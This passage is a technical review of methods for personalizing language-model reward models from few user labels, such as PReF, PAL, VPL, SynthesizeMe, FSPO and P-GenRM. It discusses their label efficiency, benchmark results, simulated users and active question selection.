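If a user labels incorrectly at rate e, a change in their weights moves the recorded probability by only (1 − 2e) times as much as it would without errors. Information depends on the square of that movement, so near p = 1/2 each label carries (1 − 2e)²/4 units instead of 1/4. The number of labels needed for the same precision therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20%, and 6.3 at 30%. For example, at a 20% error rate, a user must give 67 labels to match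 the precision of 24 error-free ones.

Slips raise the number of labels needed by a larger factor when the user has a clear preference. If someone intends to choose A 90% of the time, a 10% error rate multiplies the labels needed by about 2.6, compared with 1.6 when they are nearly indifferent. A surprising choice is normally strong evidence about the user's taste, but if slips are common, it may only be a mistake.

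Extra labels compensate for random mistakes but not for habits, such as always picking the answer on the left. A developer has to randomize the order of the answers to turn this habit into random noise, which extra labels can offset.

### PReF with simulated and real users

Shenfeld and colleagues ran their main tests on two datasets whose labels did not come from people. For one, Attributes, they told GPT-4o to judge answers as a user who prefers two traits, such as concise and formal answers. Choosing two of seven attributes, and one of two directions for each, gives 84 such users. All of them labelled the same 100 pairs.

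The other dataset is called "PRISM" in the paper, but GPT-4o produced its labels, because PReF needs many users' judgements of the same pair and the original PRISM data lacks them. The team gave GPT-4o each PRISM participant's profile, including age, religion and stated values, and asked which answer that person would choose. GPT-4o role-played fifty users for each pair, giving about 110,000 labels. The results therefore show how quickly PReF can learn GPT-4o's predictions of a person's choices, which are probably simpler and more consistent than the choices the person would actually make.

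After only five labels from a new user, PReF predicted that user's choices on these datasets better than a pooled reward model did. With fewer than 10 labels, its lead on a standard measure of ranking accuracy was 10 to 15%. The team also used the learned rewards to produce personalized answers, which a language model compared with ordinary ones. On Attributes, the personalized answers won 77% of comparisons after five labels, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. The small gain from 10 to 20 labels supports the paper's statement that 10 to 20 questions are enough to find a user's weights.

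PReF does this well with ten labels, even though the calculation above suggests that they leave a lot of uncertainty, partly because of how Attributes is designed. Each user cares about exactly two traits, and the team wrote the paired answers to contrast on such traits, so feature differences are large and preferences are strong. PReF also chooses which questions to ask each user. And a rough idea of a user's taste, such as knowing that they want short answers but not how strongly, can be enough to produce an answer they like better than a generic one.

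For the role-played PRISM users, the team also varied the number of functions, with 40 labels from each new user. Accuracy improved up to about six functions and very little after that. More functions can describe tastes in finer detail, but each adds another weight to estimate from the same 40 labels. The singular value decomposition suggested a similar number, since the patterns after the first few explained much less of the table. A developer could use the decomposition to estimate the number of functions with little computation before training anything.

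Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with only 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a revision of it to match those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The base functions were learned from the simulated Attributes users, so functions learned without human labels were at least partly useful for real people.

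It is unclear how much of that 67% came from personalization, because the study did not test revisions chosen for somebody else or revisions that suited the average volunteer. If most volunteers liked concise, confident answers, a single style could have beaten GPT-4o's default without any individual labels. Results also varied widely, with some volunteers choosing the personalized answer almost every time and others close to indifferent.

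### Prototypes, inferred vectors and learned starting points

PReF's weights can be any numbers, positive or negative. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each user as a mixture of K prototype users, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. Someone might be 70% one prototype and 30% another. In one version of PAL, every user has an ideal point in the same space as the responses, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point. Another version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can want a brief answer about the weather and a detailed one about a medical diagnosis.

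Chen and colleagues prove how much the prototypes reduce the number of labels needed per user in a simplified version of the ideal-point model. If a language model represents each response with D numbers, the number of labels needed per user in earlier theory grows in proportion to D. With K prototypes, it grows in proportion to K, apart from logarithmic factors, because labels from all users contribute to learning everything else. For a new user who gives m labels, the error in placing the user among the prototypes scales as √(K/m), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

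The theorem also requires the number of training users to grow at least as fast as D², which is about 17 million when D is 4,096. The theory leaves out constants, so 17 million is not an estimate of how many users PAL needs in practice. But the requirement does show that needing fewer labels from each new user can depend on having a large shared dataset.

In experiments, PAL needed far fewer people. One test used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, labeled so that the larger group of users always preferred the longer summary and the smaller group the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten labels from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, compared with 92.8% for known users. With 20 labels from each new user, it predicted both groups' choices equally well. The method of Li and colleagues, which treats all new users alike, was right about 55% of the time.

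This is close to the easiest case, because the system only has to decide which of two groups a user belongs to. If each label identifies the right group 90% of the time, a majority vote over three labels is right 97% of the time. Estimating six independent weights is much harder. In a separate simulation with users spread between the prototypes, PAL needed about 40 labels to do as well on new users as on known ones.

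*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes variational preference learning (VPL), in which a neural network called an encoder processes the user's labels, replacing the step of fitting weights. The encoder turns each labelled pair into a list of numbers, combines the lists, and returns a probability distribution over vectors that might describe the user. The reward model scores responses using a vector drawn from that distribution. During training, the encoder receives some of a person's labels and the reward model has to predict others, so the encoder learns which choices help predict the rest. A new user only has to answer a few questions, with no further training. The distribution also shows how uncertain the system still is about the user.

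Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on users constructed from existing quality scores. One user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two agreed. Given two to eight labels from a user, VPL predicted about 75% of choices, while a pooled model stayed at 50% because the users always disagreed. With four user types, VPL's accuracy fell to 61%. Barreto and colleagues reproduced this test as closely as they could and got almost the same figure with their weighted-sum model. In both versions, the test users were of the same types as the training users, so a new user's labels only had to show which of those types the user belonged to.

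Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three methods on their Attributes users. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method's personalized answers beat ordinary ones.

| Labels from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL was as good as PReF after five labels but stopped improving after ten. VPL's encoder can learn in advance what a few typical answers imply, whereas PReF's regression keeps refining its estimate as labels arrive. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced PReF, and it used simulated users built from separate traits, which suit PReF's weighted sum. Every method got the same small number of tuning attempts, and PAL in particular might do better with more.

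*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to place a new user without regression or an encoder. The method finds existing users who liked some of the same responses as the newcomer. It then averages those users' vectors, giving more weight to users whose predicted choices best match the newcomer's labels. Choi and colleagues designed the method for users who each give only about 8 or 16 labels, and tested it on 10,000 simulated users.

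Meta Reward Modeling keeps the weighted sum but learns the weights from which fitting starts. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains these starting weights, which all users share, by repeatedly simulating the arrival of a new user. In each simulation, the system adjusts the starting weights slightly to fit 10% of a training user's labels, then measures the error on the other 90%. It then changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the same small adjustment would have produced a smaller error. Users with larger errors count for more in this training. By contrast, PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so a PReF user who has given no labels gets the same score for every answer.

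Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on labels from real people. They trained the model on half of PRISM's participants and adapted it to the other half, using about three conversations from each new user. It predicted 65.2% of the new users' held-out choices, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model. Some of that one-point gain came from using a newer pretrained reward model to represent the text. With the older one that most competing methods used, accuracy was 64.9%. The gain over pooling was slightly larger on Reddit summaries labeled by real annotators, where 50 labels from each new user gave 69.6%, compared with 67.8% for pooling. Without the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalizing.

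For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, accuracy was about 38%, well below random guessing. This may be mostly luck. If the model were truly 65% accurate for every user and each had ten independent test pairs, the bottom tenth would still average about 37%.

These results required only two base functions, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. The participants' tastes may differ in only a few ways that the model can detect, or three conversations may be too few to estimate more than two weights, even if tastes are much more varied.

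### When the shared functions can be learned

None of these methods can separate two functions unless the training users differ in how they weight one relative to the other. Suppose one function measures brevity, another measures humour, and every training user's weight on humour is exactly twice their weight on brevity. Their labels depend only on the combination brevity + 2 × humour, so training can recover that combination but not the two functions separately. Adding more users with the same ratio would not help. The model would then make poor predictions for a new user who likes brevity and dislikes humour. In principle, one training user with a different ratio is enough to separate the two functions, although a reliable estimate would take more.

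*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalizes this requirement as the user-diversity condition. The condition holds if the average of w wᵀ over users has full rank, where w is a user's list of weights and w wᵀ is the J × J table of products of those weights. Full rank means that every combination of the functions matters to at least one user. With six functions, this takes at least six users, none of whose weight lists is a combination of the others. The exact condition is slightly weaker, because an error in the functions is harmless if it never changes which response is best for any user.

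Kang also considers a system that repeatedly shows answers, records users' choices and updates its estimates. Regret is the total reward users lose when the system's top-ranked answer is not their favourite. If the condition holds, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if the system always follows its current best estimate. If the condition fails, then for every learning method in a broad class, there are preferences for which regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. When labels are collected in advance and the condition holds, expected regret falls exponentially as the dataset grows.

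These guarantees cover a fixed set of users who all contribute labels, so they don't establish how many labels a newcomer must give. They also assume that a weighted sum describes everyone's preferences exactly and that each user's favourite response is better than the runner-up by some minimum amount. A fixed limit can still be high. Kang's simulation, with ten users and ten functions, ran for 400,000 rounds, an average of 40,000 choices per user. Most of the regret came early in the run, but few people would answer even a small fraction of that many questions.

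Annotation rules can remove diversity before training begins. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a large set of choices between generated images and beat the previous best model with only one prototype, and so no personalization. They suggest that datasets of this kind may contain little real disagreement because annotators often follow strict rubrics, and a few people supply much of the data. When annotators follow a rubric, their labels reflect what the rubric rewards, so a developer can't recover personal tastes from those labels however many people gave them.

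### Users whose tastes lie outside the functions

Even a diverse training population will lack some tastes. If a user cares a great deal about whether an answer names its sources, and none of the six functions measures this, no setting of the six weights can express the preference. If tastes outside the functions account for half the variation in this user's scores, then under the earlier table's assumptions the system can rank at most 75% of pairs the way the user leans, even with unlimited labels. For a user whose tastes lie entirely inside the functions, the system reaches that accuracy after 24 labels.

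Leaving out the user's taste for sources can also distort the weights that the system fits. Answers that name their sources tend to be longer, so the regression may assign a positive weight to length instead. The weights will predict this user's choices fairly well as long as sources and length go together, but a chatbot that uses them to write new answers may produce long ones without any sources. A similar gap may explain why some volunteers were nearly indifferent to PReF's personalized answers. Its functions came from seven attributes of style, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that for some people, adjusting these attributes couldn't improve on GPT-4o's default.

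Restrictions on the weights can exclude users even when the functions measure the right things. Because PAL's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, every user must lie between the prototypes. With three prototypes, the possible users form a triangle. Someone who dislikes a quality that scores well under all three prototypes lies outside it, and PAL can at best pick a point on the edge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose updating the prototypes as new users arrive.

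*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a restriction on 60 simulated users with known and often opposite tastes. With one base function, LoRe, which restricts its weights in the same way as PAL, was right 51% of the time because it had to give every user the same ranking. The paper's own method, which allows negative weights, was right 89% of the time with one function. LoRe reached the same accuracy with two functions, since one could be the reverse of the other.

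Allowing negative weights can fix this problem, but a taste that no function measures requires new training data from people who share it. It is also hard to tell from a few labels which users are affected. After 15 choices, the regression treats both unusual tastes and careless answers as noise, although more labels would help only the careless user.

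## Can a language model adapt from a few labelled examples in its prompt?

A regression uses only a few numbers to describe each answer, but a language model can read the full text. A developer can put several of a user's past choices into the prompt, each with its question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and then add a new question. The model infers what the choices have in common and applies it to the new question. This method, called in-context learning, changes none of the model's parameters and requires no user weights. If someone keeps choosing answers that name their sources, the model may pick up the pattern even though no developer built a function to measure it.

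Putting a user's choices in the prompt is not reliable on its own, as Barreto and colleagues found with two language models. Newer methods therefore guide the model step by step in inferring the user's preferences, train it beforehand on many users' choices, or do both.

### What one choice leaves open

Suppose a user asks how to sleep better and sees two answers. One reads, "Go to bed at the same time every night. You'll feel the difference within a week!" The other reads, "Three measures are advisable. Avoid caffeine after noon, keep the bedroom cool, and stop using screens an hour before bed. Consult a doctor if the problem persists." The user picks the first.

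The person may have chosen the answer for its length, its tone or its content, since they may want advice on routine and not want to give up coffee. A system that attributes the choice to tone may start writing long, cheerful answers for someone who only wanted short ones. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*.

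A second choice helps only if it separates the possible explanations for the first. Another choice between a short, friendly answer and a long, formal one would not show whether the user cares about length or tone. A choice between a short, formal answer and a long, friendly one would, if both gave the same advice. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FSPO* that N either-or choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, which is eight kinds after three choices and 256 after eight. Real choices distinguish fewer because people make mistakes and some choices are easy to predict.

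A language model has an advantage because its training text has already exposed it to how readers' tastes differ. It can treat length and tone as likely reasons for the user's choice and ignore that one answer happens to contain the word "caffeine". This background knowledge plays the same role as the population prior in the six-weight calculation.

### Checking explanations against the user's other choices

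SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method, has the model propose reasons for a user's choices and then checks whether those reasons help predict the user's other choices.

1. The model sees a pair without the label and with no information about the user. It speculates about what the user might like and predicts the choice. The system discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's pairs, and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts some further choices it has put aside for checking.
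2. The model condenses the surviving reasons into a persona, a short description of the user in ordinary language. For the person with the sleep question, it might say that they like brief, encouraging advice.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system repeats the first step to find which of the user's past choices work best as examples. It again makes ten attempts and keeps the one that best predicts the choices put aside.

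The persona and the selected examples then go into the prompt whenever the model judges new answers for that user. A developer can read the persona and move it to another model.

The check is weak when a user has supplied few labels. Ryan and colleagues used the first half of each user's pairs to generate reasons, the next 20% for checking and the last 30% for testing. The median Chatbot Arena user in their data had seven pairs, which leaves one or two for checking. If ten sets of reasons were all useless and gave random predictions, at least one set would still get a single checking pair right 99.9% of the time, and both of two checking pairs right 94% of the time.

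The personas contain some information specific to their user, but less than their confident wording suggests. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched such a statement. Personas from a model with 70 billion parameters (70B) matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's statement 46 to 47% of the time, so many were evidently generic enough to fit almost anyone. Structured information and accuracy, which few users would object to, were among the most common themes in the Arena personas.

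### A benchmark built from disputed choices

To compare methods, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench by filtering Chatbot Arena and PRISM in three steps. First, they kept only users with at least five preference pairs, which reduced Arena's 13,383 users to 1,004. Next, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove questions and answers on which reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree, such as a request to sort some numbers, which left 353 Arena users. Finally, they had five language models judge each pair with the answers in both orders, and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed. Those pairs usually had one obviously better answer, or a label that looked like a mistake.

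The final benchmark has 131 Arena users with 1,338 pairs and about 720 PRISM participants with 16,705 pairs. The Arena part covers about 1% of the original users, and only their most contestable questions. Half the users in the benchmark are test users.

| Method | Arena, 8B model | Arena, 70B model | PRISM, 8B model | PRISM, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, no user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
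| Untuned model with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| VPL | 54.9% | not tested | 58.2% | not tested |
| PAL | 56.7% | not tested | 54.2% | not tested |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the untuned 8B model on Arena, but the pooled reward model did better with no information about the user. The pooled model also beat VPL, PAL and Group Preference Optimization, another method that learns from a user's labels. Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to the pooled model changed its accuracy by less than two points in either direction, which is within the margin of error.

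The pooled model learned what Arena voters and PRISM participants generally like from 23,025 Arena entries and 43,532 PRISM entries. These included the test users' earlier choices, but not who had made them. The untuned models had no such training, and the third filter also put them at a disadvantage by removing the pairs on which language models agreed most. Part of SynthesizeMe's gain over an untuned model could therefore come from learning the tastes of Arena voters in general. The pooled model is the fairer baseline for a developer who already has thousands of labels from similar users.

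The examples seem to matter more than the persona. With the 70B model on Arena, examples alone gave 62.0%, the same as examples and persona together. The persona alone gave 53.7%, which is lower than the result with no information about the user.

More pairs from each user helped on Arena, where accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra pair between two and 15. Some of this rise may come from a change in which users were measured, because only the most active ones had 15 pairs. Accuracy on PRISM did not rise comparably. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because extra pairs there rarely bring new topics.

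### Training on simulated users

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) trains a model to adapt from a few choices. Each training round puts several of one user's choices in the prompt, then trains the model on another of that user's preference pairs with a variant of DPO. The next round may involve a user with opposite tastes, so the model can do well across rounds only by using the choices in the prompt. After training, the model adapts to a new user without changing its parameters. In an extended version, the model writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

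This training needs many users with many labels each, so Singh and colleagues simulated the users. For general questions, such as how to spend a weekend, they created 1,500 personas that differed in age, gender and location. Language models wrote pairs of answers and labelled which one each persona would prefer. At first, the personas were too vague to give consistent labels. A persona with no stated diet might prefer a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When a description didn't settle a choice, the labelling model picked an answer at random and added a matching preference to the description, so that later choices would agree. Before this step, the labels were about as unpredictable as a 66/34 split. Afterwards, they were about as unpredictable as a 97/3 split, a consistency few real people would match.

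The team measured how often GPT-4o, judging on behalf of new simulated users, preferred FSPO's answers to those of the original 3B model.

| Choices in the prompt | FSPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

A model tuned on the same simulated labels without any user information won 72.4% of comparisons against the same original model. FSPO therefore needed more than four choices from a user to do better than this pooled model. With the written description added, FSPO won 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.9% for the original model when its prompt contained the persona's true description.

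Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO with 50 people recruited online. Each person chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and the model used these choices to personalize its answers to 11 other questions. People preferred its answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate answers in the simulated dataset 72% of the time. The team matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so length alone doesn't explain the preference for FSPO's answers.

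This is good evidence that training on simulated users can produce answers that real people like. It is weaker evidence for personalization, because neither comparison was with a model tuned on everyone's preferences. Among simulated users, a model tuned that way won 72% of comparisons with the original model, so some of the 68% among real people could also come from learning preferences that users share.

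Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. The 82.8% is hard to reconcile with other methods' results on this dataset, which are mostly near or below 65%. Singh and colleagues describe the test only briefly. If pairs from the same conversation appeared in both the prompt and the test, that overlap would inflate the score.

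### Writing scoring criteria for each question

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, observe that the same person can want different things from different answers. Their reward model, P-GenRM, writes out its reasoning. It reads three of the user's past choices and the new question, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, and turns the description into weighted criteria. It then scores two candidate answers against the criteria and predicts that the user will prefer the one with the higher total. For one PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, the criteria gave 30 points to specific, useful suggestions and 20 to correctness. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the criteria included 15 points for philosophical engagement.

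P-GenRM is trained in three stages. It first learns to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for predicting the user's choice and, with half as much weight, for covering preferences that the user had stated or a language model had inferred. The third stage gradually adds harder pairs. On Arena, putting past choices in the prompt raised an untuned 8B model's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.5%. Telling the model to write a persona and criteria raised accuracy to 62.2%, and the full training raised it to 72.7%.

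P-GenRM can then improve its prediction by using the preferences of similar users. During development, the team sorted users' preference descriptions into 50 clusters. The system assigns a new user to the nearest cluster, finds the most similar users there, and scores the answers as if each of them were asking. It averages these scores with several independent scorings based on the new user's own choices. On Arena, 16 scorings based on the user's own choices gave 73.9% accuracy. Adding eight similar users raised this to 75.9%, but 32 scorings based on the user's own choices alone gave 75.6%, so adding similar users mostly reduced the computation needed. Similar users alone gave 66.9%, and adding 16 of them to the original 16 scorings lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

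Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM to tune an 8B chatbot. Three language models rated how well its answers suited the users, and their average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. The users did not rate the answers.

### Are three pairs enough?

P-GenRM uses three preference pairs from each user. The team chose that number based on an experiment on Arena, in which they trained and tested P-GenRM with one to four pairs per user and no data from other users.

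| Pairs from the user | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled reward model) | 67.2% | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 points |

Zhang and colleagues argue that checking whether a user is consistent takes at least three choices, because one may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern. P-GenRM did worse than the pooled model with one or two pairs, but beat it by 5.5 points with three. Its advantage was smaller with 70B models (73.4% against 71.1%) and on PRISM (two to three points).

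Three labels reveal little about a person. In the best-case calculation for six weights, a system given three labels would pick the answer the user tends to prefer in only about 61% of new pairs. P-GenRM's 72.7% is higher because the model also uses whatever it has learned about answers that most people like.

Other methods kept improving beyond three pairs. SynthesizeMe improved on Arena up to 15 pairs, and FSPO gained most between four and eight. P-GenRM's Arena test also excluded anyone with fewer than five pairs and any question on which language models agreed. Zhang and colleagues tried three past interactions per user on a second dataset, where P-GenRM had to rank six language models by how well they answered personal questions. Its rankings matched the reference rankings slightly better than a much larger untuned model's did. The difference, summed over three topics, was the smallest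 that a ranking of six items can produce, and the reference scores came from language models. The evidence that three pairs suffice is therefore limited to P-GenRM on the Arena part of PersonalRewardBench.

Many more examples may not remove every error either. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. They proved that for some new users, the model's predicted probabilities stay wrong no matter how many either-or choices it is given.

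This network averages the user's choices and then applies one fixed conversion to the average, which can misjudge how strong a preference is. Suppose one user picks the shorter answer 73% of the time and another picks it 95% of the time. If short counts as +1 and long as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.90. A conversion that is correct for the first user still identifies the second user's favourite, but it predicts 88% instead of 95%, because the average rises more and more slowly as a preference gets stronger.

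This is a limit of the simplified network. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover both users' preferences from enough labels, and a real language model may do better because it has many layers. Sun and colleagues removed the error by also giving the network the time each person took to choose.

### Starting from a single example

Some papers report good results from one example, but the example contains more information than a single preference label. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of the person's own writing. The model compares two texts with the sample, reasons about their style, and picks the one closer to the person's. A 7B version was right 93.8% of the time on news articles and 94.6% on a mixture of emails and essays.

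A page of someone's prose contains hundreds of word choices, whereas a preference label records one decision between two texts. The task is also easier than predicting preferences. In some of the pairs that Li and colleagues constructed, the preferred text is an existing text with up to six words replaced by synonyms, or the rejected text is off topic. The main tests covered only five authors, and an untuned 70B model did about as well. Recognizing how people write also doesn't establish what they like to read, since someone who writes rambling emails may still want concise answers.

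*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) introduces LatentPersonal, which adapts a language model to a user from an example consisting of a prompt and the response the user wanted. An encoder turns the example into 16 numbers, and each number controls the strength of one adjustment to the model's parameters. All users share the same 16 adjustments, much as PReF's users share base reward functions. Adapting to a new user requires no further training.

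GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the content of the resulting answers suited each user, from 1 to 10. On PRISM, the original model scored 4.18. One example raised this only to 4.28, while eight raised it to 5.79. Putting the eight examples directly into the prompt gave a similar score, 5.84.

On HiCUPID, a dataset of conversations with a personalized assistant, a single example raised the score from 3.57 to 5.95, and the next three added nothing. One example may be enough to identify a HiCUPID user, but much of the gain could come from learning what a good HiCUPID answer looks like, because Chen and colleagues trained LatentPersonal on other users from the same dataset. The small gain on PRISM suggests that a single example reveals little about a real person's tastes.

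### The shared data behind a few examples

All five methods ask little of a new user, but they need other data first.

| Method | What each new user supplies | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe | Usually 5 to 15 pairs | 345 PRISM users, for tuning the instructions for writing personas |
| FSPO | 8 pairs (9 in the test with people) | About 362,000 simulated examples for general questions |
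| P-GenRM | 3 pairs | Part of PersonalRewardBench, which has about 18,000 pairs |
| PersRM-R1 | 1 sample of writing | About 17,200 pairs made from the work of 63 authors |
| LatentPersonal | 1 to 8 prompts with responses | Other users from the same dataset, with up to 20 examples from each per training round |

SynthesizeMe is the easiest to start with because it doesn't require tuning the language model, and instructions refined on PRISM also worked on Arena. P-GenRM was more accurate, but it depends on labels from people who resemble its future users. If 6,000 new users each supplied three preference pairs, they would together supply as many as PersonalRewardBench contains.

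FSPO uses simulated labels instead of human ones for training. Singh and colleagues generated about 1.38 million examples across three tasks, including those for testing. When they kept only a tenth of the simulated data for each user, FSPO's win rate with eight choices in the prompt fell from 82.6% to 70.1%, below that of the pooled model trained on the full set.

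## Can better-chosen questions reduce the number of labels?

The amount of information in a label depends on the responses the user compares. In the calculation with six weights, it grew with the square of the difference between the responses. A developer can therefore learn more from each label by showing responses that differ more and by choosing each user's next comparison based on their earlier answers.

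### Responses that express different values

Responses to the same prompt often differ in wording but express the same values. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens before they built Community Alignment. They used two dimensions that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

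In the YouGov survey, 15,000 people chose among a balanced response, two responses from opposite ends of a dimension, and a language model's default reply. Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people leaning towards each combination of values. The team then had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a region that covered only 41% of the human scores.

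Developers usually produce candidate responses by temperature sampling, which runs the model separately for each response with some randomness in its choice of words. On average across the models, only 15% of four-response sets produced this way contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival response. Adding randomness did not reliably increase the variety of values. When a set contains no traditional response, a user with traditional values has to pick something else, and the label reveals little or nothing about those values.

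Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to enter the set if a similar one is already there. Zhang and colleagues did this by instructing a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four together, it can make each one differ from those before it. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. With independent sampling, a model that gives a traditional answer 4% of the time will include one in about 15% of sets of four, and would need sets of 23 to reach 60%.

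The team also tested whether the wider coverage helps a model learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, generated candidate responses in three ways, and had GPT-4o choose the response closest to a given value. The table shows how often an 8B model expressed that value better than the original model after DPO training on these choices.

| Value favoured by the labels | One model, sampled separately | 21 models, sampled separately | One model, negatively correlated |
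|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

One model instructed to vary its answers was much more useful than 21 models sampled separately. However, GPT-4o both chose the labels and scored the results, and each model learned from thousands of labels that all favoured one value, far more than a single user supplies. When the same 8B model was given only ten prompts with their chosen responses as examples, it won just 52.5% of comparisons for traditional values and 42.8% for survival values, even with the more varied candidates. Varied candidates let a preference show up in the labels, but learning that preference still requires enough evidence.

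Community Alignment uses negatively correlated sampling to generate three of the four candidate answers in the opening turn of each conversation. The fourth is a model's default answer.

### Asking about the least certain prediction

Varied candidates help with every user, but the most useful comparison differs between users. PReF, which describes each user by weights on shared base reward functions, chooses the next comparison after each answer. It refits the user's weights and finds which other weights are still plausible. With two weights, the plausible values form an ellipse around the current estimate. The ellipse is longest in the direction about which the user's labels provide the least information.

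For any new pair, the system can calculate how far its predicted score difference would move if the true weights lay elsewhere in the ellipse. PReF asks about the pair for which this movement is largest. If d is the list of differences between the two responses on the base functions, the movement is proportional to

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d),

where H is a table of the information collected so far. H starts with the penalty β for each weight, and each label adds p(1 − p) times the products of the entries in d. If every earlier comparison tested one function at a time, the expression under the root is simply d₁²/h₁ + d₂²/h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the amounts of information about the two weights.

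Suppose the functions measure brevity and humour, and β is 1. A user compared 12 pairs that differed only in brevity, by one unit, and picked the shorter answer six times. The user also compared four pairs that differed only in humour, by one unit, and picked the funnier answer every time. The regression gives brevity a weight of 0 and humour a weight of 1.04. Each brevity label provides 1/4 unit of information, so h₁ is 1 + 12/4 = 4. Each humour label provides about 0.19 units at the fitted weight, so h₂ is about 1.77.

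| How the next pair differs | Predicted choice | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity by 1 | 50% for the shorter answer | √(1/4) = 0.50 |
| Humour by 1 | 74% for the funnier answer | √(1/1.77) = 0.75 |
| Brevity by 0.6 and humour by 0.8 | 70% for the shorter, funnier answer | √(0.36/4 + 0.64/1.77) = 0.67 |

PReF would choose a question about humour. A rule that picked the question with the prediction closest to 50% would choose brevity again, even though 12 answers already suggest that the user hardly cares about it. A prediction of 50% can mean either that the system has no information about the user's taste or that the user is indifferent, and another question helps only in the first case.

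PReF finds the longest axis of the ellipse and steers a language model to write two responses on opposite sides along that axis, so it doesn't have to find a suitable pair among existing responses. Shenfeld and colleagues use an approximate ellipse because the most accurate known region of plausible weights is too slow to search. The approximation weakens their theoretical guarantee considerably as the number of functions grows, but the weaker constant is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change which pair ranks highest.

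With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The size of the reduction depends on how much random pairs differ in each trait. If they differed by one unit in brevity but only 0.3 in humour, 12 pairs chosen to differ by a full unit in humour could reveal as much about a user's taste in humour as 133 random pairs. The study with 28 volunteers did not compare chosen questions with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the reduction carries over to real people.

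### Inferring preferences from related ones

PReF's penalty treats a new user's weights as unrelated to one another, but many preferences are correlated. Someone who dislikes a conversational tone may well want formal definitions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a method that uses these correlations. Each CAPE question names a criterion, such as humour or real-world examples, and the user rates it from 1 (avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer) or expresses no preference, rather than comparing responses.

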